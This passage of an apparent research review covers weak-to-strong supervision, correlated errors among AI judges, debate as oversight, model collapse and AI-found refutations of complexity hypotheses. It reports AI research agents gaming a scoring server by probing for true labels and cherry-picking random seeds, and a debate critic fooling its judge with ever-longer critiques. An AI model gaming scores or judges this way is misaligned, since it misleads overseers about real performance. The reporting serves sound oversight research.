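The error rates can be estimated without an answer key. Take two groups of examples. In one, the student gives A a 90% chance of being better, and the teacher picks A 66% of the time. In the other, the student gives A a 10% chance, and the teacher picks A 34% of the time. Let t be the chance that the teacher picks A when A is better, and f the chance that it picks A when B is better:

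- 0.9t + 0.1f = 0.66
- 0.1t + 0.9f = 0.34

The solution is t = 0.7 and f = 0.3, so the teacher is right 70% of the time. The agents' method is a more elaborate version of this that lets the error rates vary with features such as the teacher's confidence and how stable the student's answer is when the question is reworded. It then trains the student on the combined labels, re-estimates the error rates with the improved student, and repeats.

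These estimates are reliable only if the student's confidence matches its accuracy. If the student is right 70% of the time when it claims 90%, the same figures imply that the teacher is right 90% of the time. The method would still estimate the teacher's accuracy at 70% and wrongly overrule many of its labels. It also assumes that, within each group, the teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's. If both learned the same error in pretraining, the method would count their agreement as evidence.

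### How well the methods held up

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of two of the agents' methods on other tasks, with the same pair of models. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging maths solutions and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice what the researchers' methods achieved on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much poorer for code.

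Anthropic also tried the noisy-channel method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers had tried only one simple way of asking for them. The technical report identifies the noisy-channel method as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* instead reports that the winning method failed in production, and Anthropic's own summary also calls the method tested there the most effective one.

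The agents also looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and used that answer instead of the teacher's label. On code, agents worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models were usually right, or ran the code to see if it worked. Some trained the same method many times with different random numbers and kept the result that happened to score highest.

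A few agents recovered true labels from the server by changing one prediction and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new answer was right. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and it used the chat task for the main result because that task was harder to game. Still, the agents had unlimited submissions, so they were in effect choosing methods by their scores on the test questions. The results on maths and code are therefore better evidence than the original score.

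Starting the agents in different directions seemed to help. Each of the nine received a vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Another team of nine, given no suggestions, soon converged on a few similar ideas, mostly ways of training the student on its own predictions. That team progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score, though still almost three times the researchers' 0.23.

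This compares only one team with one other, and a later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, did not find the same benefit. In that study, newer agents developed training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. Giving five agents different ideas from experienced researchers did not improve the results, and scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or shrank slightly. The difference may be because the later agents received specific proposals instead of vague hints. In the April work, a list of specific ideas prepared in advance had led to much worse results than vague directions.

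### Learning when to believe the teacher

Developers who have correct answers to other questions can use them to learn to recognize the teacher's mistakes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, which they call a trust function, on questions with known answers. It uses the teacher's internal numbers at the end of an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. They then apply it to the teacher's answers on new questions and train the student only on the answers with the highest estimates. The table gives the students' accuracy after training on equal numbers of examples.

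| Task and student | Teacher's accuracy | Randomly chosen teacher labels | Trusted teacher labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo 13B | 43.1% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition maths, Qwen 8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The general-knowledge student achieved only 12% of the possible gain from correct labels when trained on the random labels, but 96% when trained on the trusted ones. The trust function can identify good labels from a poor teacher because even a teacher that is usually wrong may have different internal numbers when it is right than when it is wrong.

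In the third row, trusted labels did better than the supposedly correct ones. A chess program rated some of the teacher's moves as stronger than the puzzle collection's official answers, but this explains only a small part of the gain. Replacing those moves with the official answers lowered the student's accuracy only from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the gain came from which puzzles the trust function selected. The last row shows that the method doesn't always close the gap.

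The known answers for general knowledge came from MMLU, and the trust function then worked on five other multiple-choice tests. The known answers for maths came from an easier set of problems, and those for chess came from other puzzles in the same collection. The trust function became less reliable when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Developers therefore need correct answers to similar questions, though not to the ones the student will learn from.

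*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses correct answers differently, to help label the steps in a model's reasoning. The questions ask whether switching off one gene in a cell changes the activity of another. Experiments have settled the final answers, but nobody has checked the individual steps of the AI-written reasoning. To train a model that scores each step, Chan and colleagues collected rough labels from other models. One model judged every step three times, each time with different background information. Smaller models continued the reasoning from each step several times, and the step passed if at least half of the attempts reached the right answer.

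They then measured how far the labellers agree about each step and how far they agree, on average, about the 20 steps most similar to it. A step can have both kinds of consensus, either one alone, or neither, which makes four groups.

In a test of the scoring model, another model wrote eight answers to each question about a type of cell left out of training, and the scoring model chose the best. Answers were graded by F1 score, which accounts for both missed effects and false alarms and has a maximum of 100%. Picking the most common answer, without a scoring model, scored 55.6%. A scoring model trained on all 351,000 chains of reasoning raised this to 64.0%, and one trained on 100,000 selected chains reached about 64.5%. The selected chains came as evenly as possible from all four groups, because steps with unanimous agreement were often trivial.

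In a separate test, training on only the labels with both kinds of consensus, about 62% of the total, still gave a score close to 64%. Labels with agreement only among the neighbouring steps were poor training material alone but helped when added to the labels with both kinds. The gains over training on all the labels are small, so the results are better evidence that fewer labels are enough than that filtering improves accuracy. Consensus is also weaker evidence here than it looks, because three of the verdicts on each step came from the same model, and all the labellers used the same final answers.

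Developers who can check even a few of the teacher's labels on the task itself can get a guarantee that no measure of agreement provides. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use such checks to decide how high a trust score must be. If developers check n randomly chosen labels above a threshold and find a share r to be wrong, then with 95% confidence the true share is at most:

- r + √(ln 20 / 2n)

If developers check 500 labels and find 3% wrong, the limit is 0.03 + 0.055, or 8.5%. The formula applies to a threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds and keeping the best weakens the guarantee. In one test, a 10% limit allowed only 16.1% of the teacher's labels to be kept, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. The limit holds for systematic errors as well as random ones, because the developers compare the labels with correct answers instead of with one another.

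## Can models correct one another as researchers do?

Developers who have no correct labels to compare with often use other models as checkers. Scientists also check one another, as when colleagues repeat a measurement, critics attack an argument, or newcomers arrive with no stake in the old view. Researchers have tested something like each of these on models.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

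A second model is an independent check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this using published answers to multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the study took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

In one collection, covering 71 models, each question has three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. In the other, covering 349 models, questions usually have nine wrong options, and the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

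Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

- similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each got 80% of four-option questions right and their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The real measure uses the probability a model gives each option, not just its top choice. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy.

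Neither result shows where the shared mistakes come from. Models may pick them up from the same text, but models that had learned from different text could also choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible. Good models will also share some "mistakes" that are really correct answers marked wrong because the reference answer is faulty. Faulty reference answers probably aren't the main explanation, though. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough estimates of quantities and tended to err in the same direction on the same items. Leaving out the 5.5% of items with a suspect reference answer changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

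### What shared errors do to a vote

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that both models fail on exactly the same items. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

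- 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more judges of the same sort would never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong.

Other panels show the same pattern. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models to decide how real events had turned out. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better.

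| Panel | Single models | Majority vote | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, relation between two sentences | 71.8% (best) | 72.0% | about 94% |
| Three models, outcomes of events | about 82% each | 82.9% | about 91% |
| Three leading models, better of two replies | 91–93% | 93.3% | about 98% |

The first row somewhat exaggerates the problem, because people often disagree about such sentences and some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

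A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. The vote sometimes missed it because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

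Sometimes no model has a correct answer to pick out. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models would predict about 2%, so they underestimate how often all the models fail together. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

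Choosing models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might hope. Suppose two models each accept a share p of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is:

- p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while lowering each model's acceptance rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts from their internal numbers, the share rose slightly,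 from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Developers can catch some of these shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, this check can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak models. The errors of leading models and small open models were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models in the table did better on their own, because the small models were often wrong.

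### When the judge shares the error

Developers also use models to grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Judges underrate more accurate models for the same reason. This makes inherited errors harder to correct, because a model that stops making an error loses marks if its judge still makes it, like a pupil who doubts a mistaken teacher.

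Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Differences between models also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained strong student models on labels from weak teacher models, the students tended to gain more on tasks where their errors had been less like the teacher's.

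### Two models argue and a third party decides

A scientist who disputes a claim explains what is wrong with it. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that models could do the same in a debate. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

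Early tests of debate gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that Khan and colleagues found clear gains in 2024 when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Some of the gains Khan and colleagues found probably came from the debaters passing on evidence that the judge lacked.

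Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half. A skilled adviser can make judges less accurate than they would be with no adviser. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, but training single advisers to persuade judges did not.

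Two studies used human judges who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged statements about COVID-19. With a single adviser, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People who started with the right answer kept it only about half the time when the adviser argued against it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and the judges included models as well as people.

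| Judge | Subject | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People | Science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Science and technology | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Science and technology | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) | Science and technology | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The people in the second row started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate corrected many of them, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the fall for Gemma is too large for that.

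Carro and colleagues also let judges discuss a debate among themselves. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was right but outnumbered adopted the majority's view 25.8% of the time, while one who was wrong but outnumbered did so 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from several models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. The false arguments may not have been more persuasive in the panels of three, because the researchers had told some judges to hold false beliefs, and those judges may just have been following instructions.

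Discussion after a debate did not make groups of people more accurate. Their accuracy stayed at about 63%, roughly the same as that of a simple vote among people who hadn't talked to one another.

The format of the exchange may matter too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker judges reached more accurate verdicts in 10 of 12 comparisons when expert models tried to resolve their disagreement than when they debated to win.

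### When a flaw is easier to recognise than to find

Debate can make a judge more accurate if the critic points out a flaw that the judge could not have found alone but can recognise. For instance, once Wang gave the number 16 as a counterexample, other mathematicians could confirm with a little algebra that Grunwald's theorem was false.

Computer programs offer many such cases. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 as the largest so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. A reader may well miss the problem. If a critic suggests trying the list −3, −5, the judge can see within seconds that the program will return 0 instead of −3.

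Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and coloured-grid puzzles, using five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. One copy of the debater proposed a solution, and another could agree or disagree. In three of the pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher out of 100 with debate than when it heard only the proposer. Debate made no difference in the other two.

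In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the objection as one more opinion to summarise. Leaving out the later rounds of argument didn't change the results, so a single good objection was enough. With only five pairs, it's hard to tell whether these conditions or the models' general ability explain the successes.

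Other flaws are hard to show to anyone. A dishonest debater can build an argument with hundreds of steps and one mistake that even an honest opponent can't locate. Carlos Simpson couldn't locate the mistake in Voevodsky's proof either, although nobody was being dishonest.

Inherited errors about the world pose a different problem. In a 1950 debate on whether humans have 46 or 48 chromosomes, the debater for 48 could have cited dozens of studies, while the debater for 46 would have had little except Painter's early remark about his clearest cells. A sensible judge would have chosen 48 unless the other side had a better microscope slide.

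### Training against a critic

Developers can also use debate during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model earns a reward whenever a judge model accepts its answer. If the judge is weaker, the model may learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a second copy of the model wrote a critique and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The training didn't use the correct answers, but the researchers used them to monitor it.

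Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the run without a critic ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)). Kenton and colleagues call this the performance gap recovered, but they measure it from the run without a critic instead of from a weak teacher, so it isn't comparable to the scores of Anthropic's agents.

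The steadier accuracy is more useful than the two extra points, since a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic also learned to fool the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge found convincing whether or not the solution was right. The critic soon won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They note that this may be too short for a subtle objection, but they expect that debate training will usually go wrong without some restriction of this kind.

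### Is a new model like a new generation?

A new model can still inherit old errors because it learns from what earlier generations wrote, and a growing share of that writing comes from earlier models. If Planck's principle is right, such errors might otherwise be easy for it to drop, since developers can start it from random weights and it has no career to protect.

*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the 2024 finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models trained indiscriminately on other models' output lose the rare things in the original data and behave more narrowly. Researchers call this model collapse. If one in a hundred of a model's texts mentions some fact, and the next model learns from 200 of those texts, the chance that none of the 200 mentions the fact is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Once the fact is gone, no later model in the chain can recover it.

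Critics replied that developers don't normally throw the old data away. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that the drift stays bounded if developers keep the original human text and add the models' output to it. It also cites a complaint that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures.

Fresh data also helps, but how developers use it matters. In an experiment on image models, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) combined 32,768 original images with 10,000 generated ones and 10,000 fresh real ones. A model trained on a careful selection from this pool produced better images than the baseline, and far better images than a model trained on a random selection.

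*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that when models learn from one another, those with no direct or indirect source of natural data collapse. A model that gets plenty of natural data can also collapse if it learns from one that gets none.

All this work tests whether models preserve what people wrote, which is the wrong goal when people wrote down an inherited error. Suppose that 20% of human writing on a subject states the truth and 80% repeats the error. Suppose also that each model favours the more common version, turning odds of 4 to 1 in its training text into 16 to 1 in its output. Developers then train the next model on that output, either alone or mixed in equal parts with fresh text. The table shows what share of each model's training text states the truth.

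| Model | Only the previous model's output | Half fresh human writing | Half reports of new measurements, 90% of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2nd | 5.9% | 12.9% | 47.9% |
| 3rd | 0.4% | 11.1% | 67.9% |
| 4th | under 0.01% | 10.8% | 85.9% |

Fresh human writing keeps the truth from disappearing, but the truth's share settles at about 11%, lower than its share in the human writing. New measurements make the truth the majority view by the third model. The results in the first column closely resemble those of Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners.

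The last column is optimistic because it assumes that half of the training text reports new measurements. In practice, the text contains only a few new results among decades of repetition. The new results also have to be sound, unlike observations made with Palmer's stain.

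## Can a model reject a belief that runs through its training text?

New measurements can correct a model whose training text mostly repeats an error. But scientists have sometimes had to give up a belief shared by almost everyone they had learned from, with very little new evidence. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model can do the same. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

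In 1911 nearly everyone treated gravity as Newton had, as a force between masses. In general relativity, mass curves space and time, and falling bodies follow the curves. The model would have some clues. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein had already argued in print that no experiment in a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. But his 1911 estimate of how far the Sun bends starlight was only half the correct value, so his theory was still far from complete.

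The test is attractive because examiners can check the model's output against a known answer that is absent from its training text. But it is hard to train a model to be good enough at physics to derive the answer using only text that doesn't contain it.

### Models that have read only old books

Michael Hla tried something similar with the physics of a few years earlier in GPT-1900, a model from April 2026. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text published before 1900. Before it was exposed to anything modern, the model favoured classical concepts, and further training on physics books seemed to strengthen that preference.

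One of the problems Hla gave it was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is only a wave, a brighter beam should give each electron more energy, and any colour should work if it is bright enough. In experiments, the electron's energy depends on the colour instead. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light arrives in packets, whose energy is Planck's constant h times the frequency ν. If an electron needs an energy W to leave the metal, then:

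- greatest energy of an escaping electron = hν − W

For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, which leaves the electron with 0.8. A packet of red light carries only about 1.8, so red light releases no electrons, however bright it is.

Hla then trained GPT-1900 by reinforcement learning, with a modern model scoring its answers. The page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes a task in which the model receives evidence about the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot bodies or radioactive decay, and must work out why nineteenth-century physics can't explain it. After this training, GPT-1900 sometimes rejected the wave account of the photoelectric effect.

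Hla doubts how much this proves. The grading was informal, and the model may have learned to satisfy the scorer without reasoning its way to the answer. The scoring also brought modern ideas into a model that was supposed to have none, which I think is the most damaging problem. A scorer that knows quantum theory can give higher marks to answers that are closer to it, so the rewards gradually teach the model what the training text left out. Physicists in 1900 had no such scorer, and they had to decide for themselves which of many odd observations mattered.

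Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model of this kind in *Introducing talkie*. The model, talkie-1930, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion words and word pieces of English from before 1931. They measured the probability it assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, and the probabilities were lower for events after 1930. They also gave a series of such models example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a program that shifts every letter forward by five places, talkie changed a plus to a minus to write one that shifts them back.

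Levine and colleagues have proposed testing whether such a model can arrive at later discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They would first have to improve their filtering, because Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations, probably from modern introductions to old books or from misdated documents. A similar leak could invalidate Hassabis's test, even if it were only one page on relativity.

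The model closest to his cutoff is TypewriterLM. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained it on English text from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They tested its general ability and whether it kept to its cutoff date, but these tests don't measure discovery. They also gave several models multiple-choice school science questions, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
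|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | before 1931 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | modern | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the questions concern things nobody knew in 1913. Still, TypewriterLM does barely better than guessing on the harder school questions, so it was not going to find general relativity, and its failure would not be evidence about whether models can reject Newtonian physics. It was also trained on very little physics. The collection of Royal Society papers makes up 0.13% of its training text, and nearly all the rest is general books. All of the text is in English, while Einstein was publishing in German.

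### Worlds with different laws

Researchers can also keep the answer out of the training text by inventing laws of physics that no text describes, which lets them use current models.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro plain descriptions of three worlds whose physics differs from ours. In the first, a push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops as soon as the pull ends. The second follows Aristotle's physics, which appears in the models' training text, but nearly always as a mistake. In the third, called Decay World, every measured quantity shrinks by 1% a second, without friction or any other mechanism causing it.

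Each trial had four steps, and the model started each one in a fresh session with only its earlier answers:

1. Find rules that explain 10 to 12 observations, without using words such as "force" or "energy".
2. Rewrite the rules so that somebody else could apply them.
3. Predict what happens in new situations.
4. Look back over the work and say where it went wrong, if anywhere.

To pass, a model had to get everything right in the first three steps, and in the first two worlds its rules also had to be well organised. Zhang ran five trials per model in each world.

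| World | Trials passed | Trials with an error in steps 1–3 | Of those, the model's review found no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push sets speed | 6 of 15 | 6 | 5 |
| Aristotle's physics | 6 of 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 | 15 | 10 |

In the first world, Gemini brought back Newton's law in four of its five trials, although the observations contradicted it. GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time and failed three trials only because its rules were untidy. If only the physics had been scored, the models would have passed 9 of the 15 trials.

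In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. They always got the direction of a change right, but 23 times they got its size wrong, usually by applying the decay to energy. A spring's energy varies with the square of its swing, so this changes the answer. If a 10-centimetre swing shrinks by 1% a second, it is 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, but if the energy shrinks by 1% a second, the swing is still about 6 centimetres. The models often described the new law correctly and then calculated with the old one.

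The all-or-nothing scoring makes these results look worse than they are, and each model had only five trials. These limitations do less to explain the failed self-reviews. In most of the trials with an error, the model checked its own work and reported that nothing was wrong.

Zhang's models were told that they had to find new rules. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told 12 models only to explore a simulated room with balls and boxes, where the models could push and throw things and build simple instruments. The researchers had secretly altered one law in 14 of the 15 scenes. In one scene, for example, two balls rose into the air whenever they were close together. To score, a model had to state the altered law correctly and have done experiments that supported it.

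GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never succeeded. Nearly all of GPT-6-Astra's reports had good evidence, but most described only part of the law. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence.

The models often failed by ignoring what they saw. In one scene, a constant force drove a red ball north, but any push or throw switched the force off for a while. When GPT-6-Astra saw the ball start moving by itself, it dropped its planned experiment to investigate. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but continued with its plan. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue for each scene, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Allowing it 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, because it usually stopped after about 40.

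Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, graded all the reports. It had the altered laws to check against, so its verdicts on whether a model had found them are probably sound. Its verdicts on whether the evidence was good enough are more subjective, and the gap between GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5 depends entirely on them.

Not every failure in these worlds is a fault, because the belief the models were slow to give up is true everywhere except in the test. Polanyi would have said they were right to presume that odd observations have ordinary explanations. In the one scene with normal physics, the judge rejected 36% of reports for claiming that a law had changed or for explaining ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. One model decided that a grey tile was slippery because a ball travelled further on it, although the ball was already moving when the model pushed it. A model that questioned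 its physics more readily would probably make more discoveries and more mistakes of this kind.

### The assumptions that fell in 2026

In mathematics, models have overturned beliefs that were common in their training text. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, most people believed for decades that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid. An OpenAI model disproved this belief in May 2026.

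The beliefs overturned that October mattered more because a whole branch of computer science depended on them. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −8, −3, 1, 2, 6, 11, for example, −8, 2 and 6 do. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps for n numbers. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, works inwards from both ends to find two others that cancel it, which takes about n² steps. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no method could bring the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis set a minimum exponent of 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

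Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both with an algorithm that an internal Anthropic model had found. The exponents fall to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This has no practical use. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the work by a factor of:

- (10⁹)² / (10⁹)^1.9992 = (10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

That saves less than 2%, even if each step takes no longer than before. But the hypothesis had ruled out any improvement in the exponent.

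Researchers had two reasons to believe the hypotheses. Decades of work had produced only smaller improvements that left the exponents unchanged. They had also found many reductions, which are ways of turning one problem into another. Both 3SUM and the shortest-routes problem can be turned into a question about which links in a sparse network belong to a triangle. Researchers took this as evidence that the triangle question was hard too, since a fast method for it would give fast methods for the others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that the same reductions can be used just as well to find fast methods. Once the model had a faster method for one version of the triangle question, the existing reductions turned it into faster methods for all these problems.

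So the many hard problems supported one another less than they seemed to. People had failed to solve each of them, but one new idea was enough for the whole group. The idea relied on old tools. The model took a 1982 method for multiplying matrices and left out the operations needed only for unwanted parts of the answer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar without success, starting from a different method.

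Refutations of other hypotheses followed within weeks. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes one and insists that researchers treated such hypotheses as markers of where to concentrate their efforts, never as dogmas. That is fair, and it makes these hypotheses unlike the belief that humans have 48 chromosomes. The models were trained on papers that described 3SUM as *probably* hard, called this a hypothesis, and often explained what refuting it would take.

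The belief about matrix multiplication was more of an expectation. Multiplying two n by n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes n³ multiplications in the obvious way, or eight when n is 2. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum but found a way to use seven. Applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, his method lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

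It is 9/4. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent can be that low, and in November another that it can't be lower. For two matrices with 10,000 rows, and leaving constant factors aside, the exponents mean:

- exponent 3: 10¹² operations
- exponent 9/4: 10⁹ operations
- exponent 2: 10⁸ operations

The November proof assumes that a faster method exists and applies it repeatedly to shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. The resulting networks would be smaller than a separate theorem allows.

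### Why it helps to have a proof

Nobody should believe that 3SUM is easier than everyone thought just because an AI model says so. Decades of failed attempts are decent evidence against it, and models say false things with confidence. Even a fairly reliable check accepts many wrong challenges to established teaching, but a proof assistant such as Lean accepts almost none. Anthropic's model checked the main 3SUM results in Lean, and OpenAI did the same for the matrix exponent, so neither result depends on trusting a model.

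Other researchers then developed their own approaches. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a different fast method for 3SUM. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extends the October bound to every number system of the relevant kind. OpenAI's argument had shown that fast methods must exist but had not produced one, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplies them.

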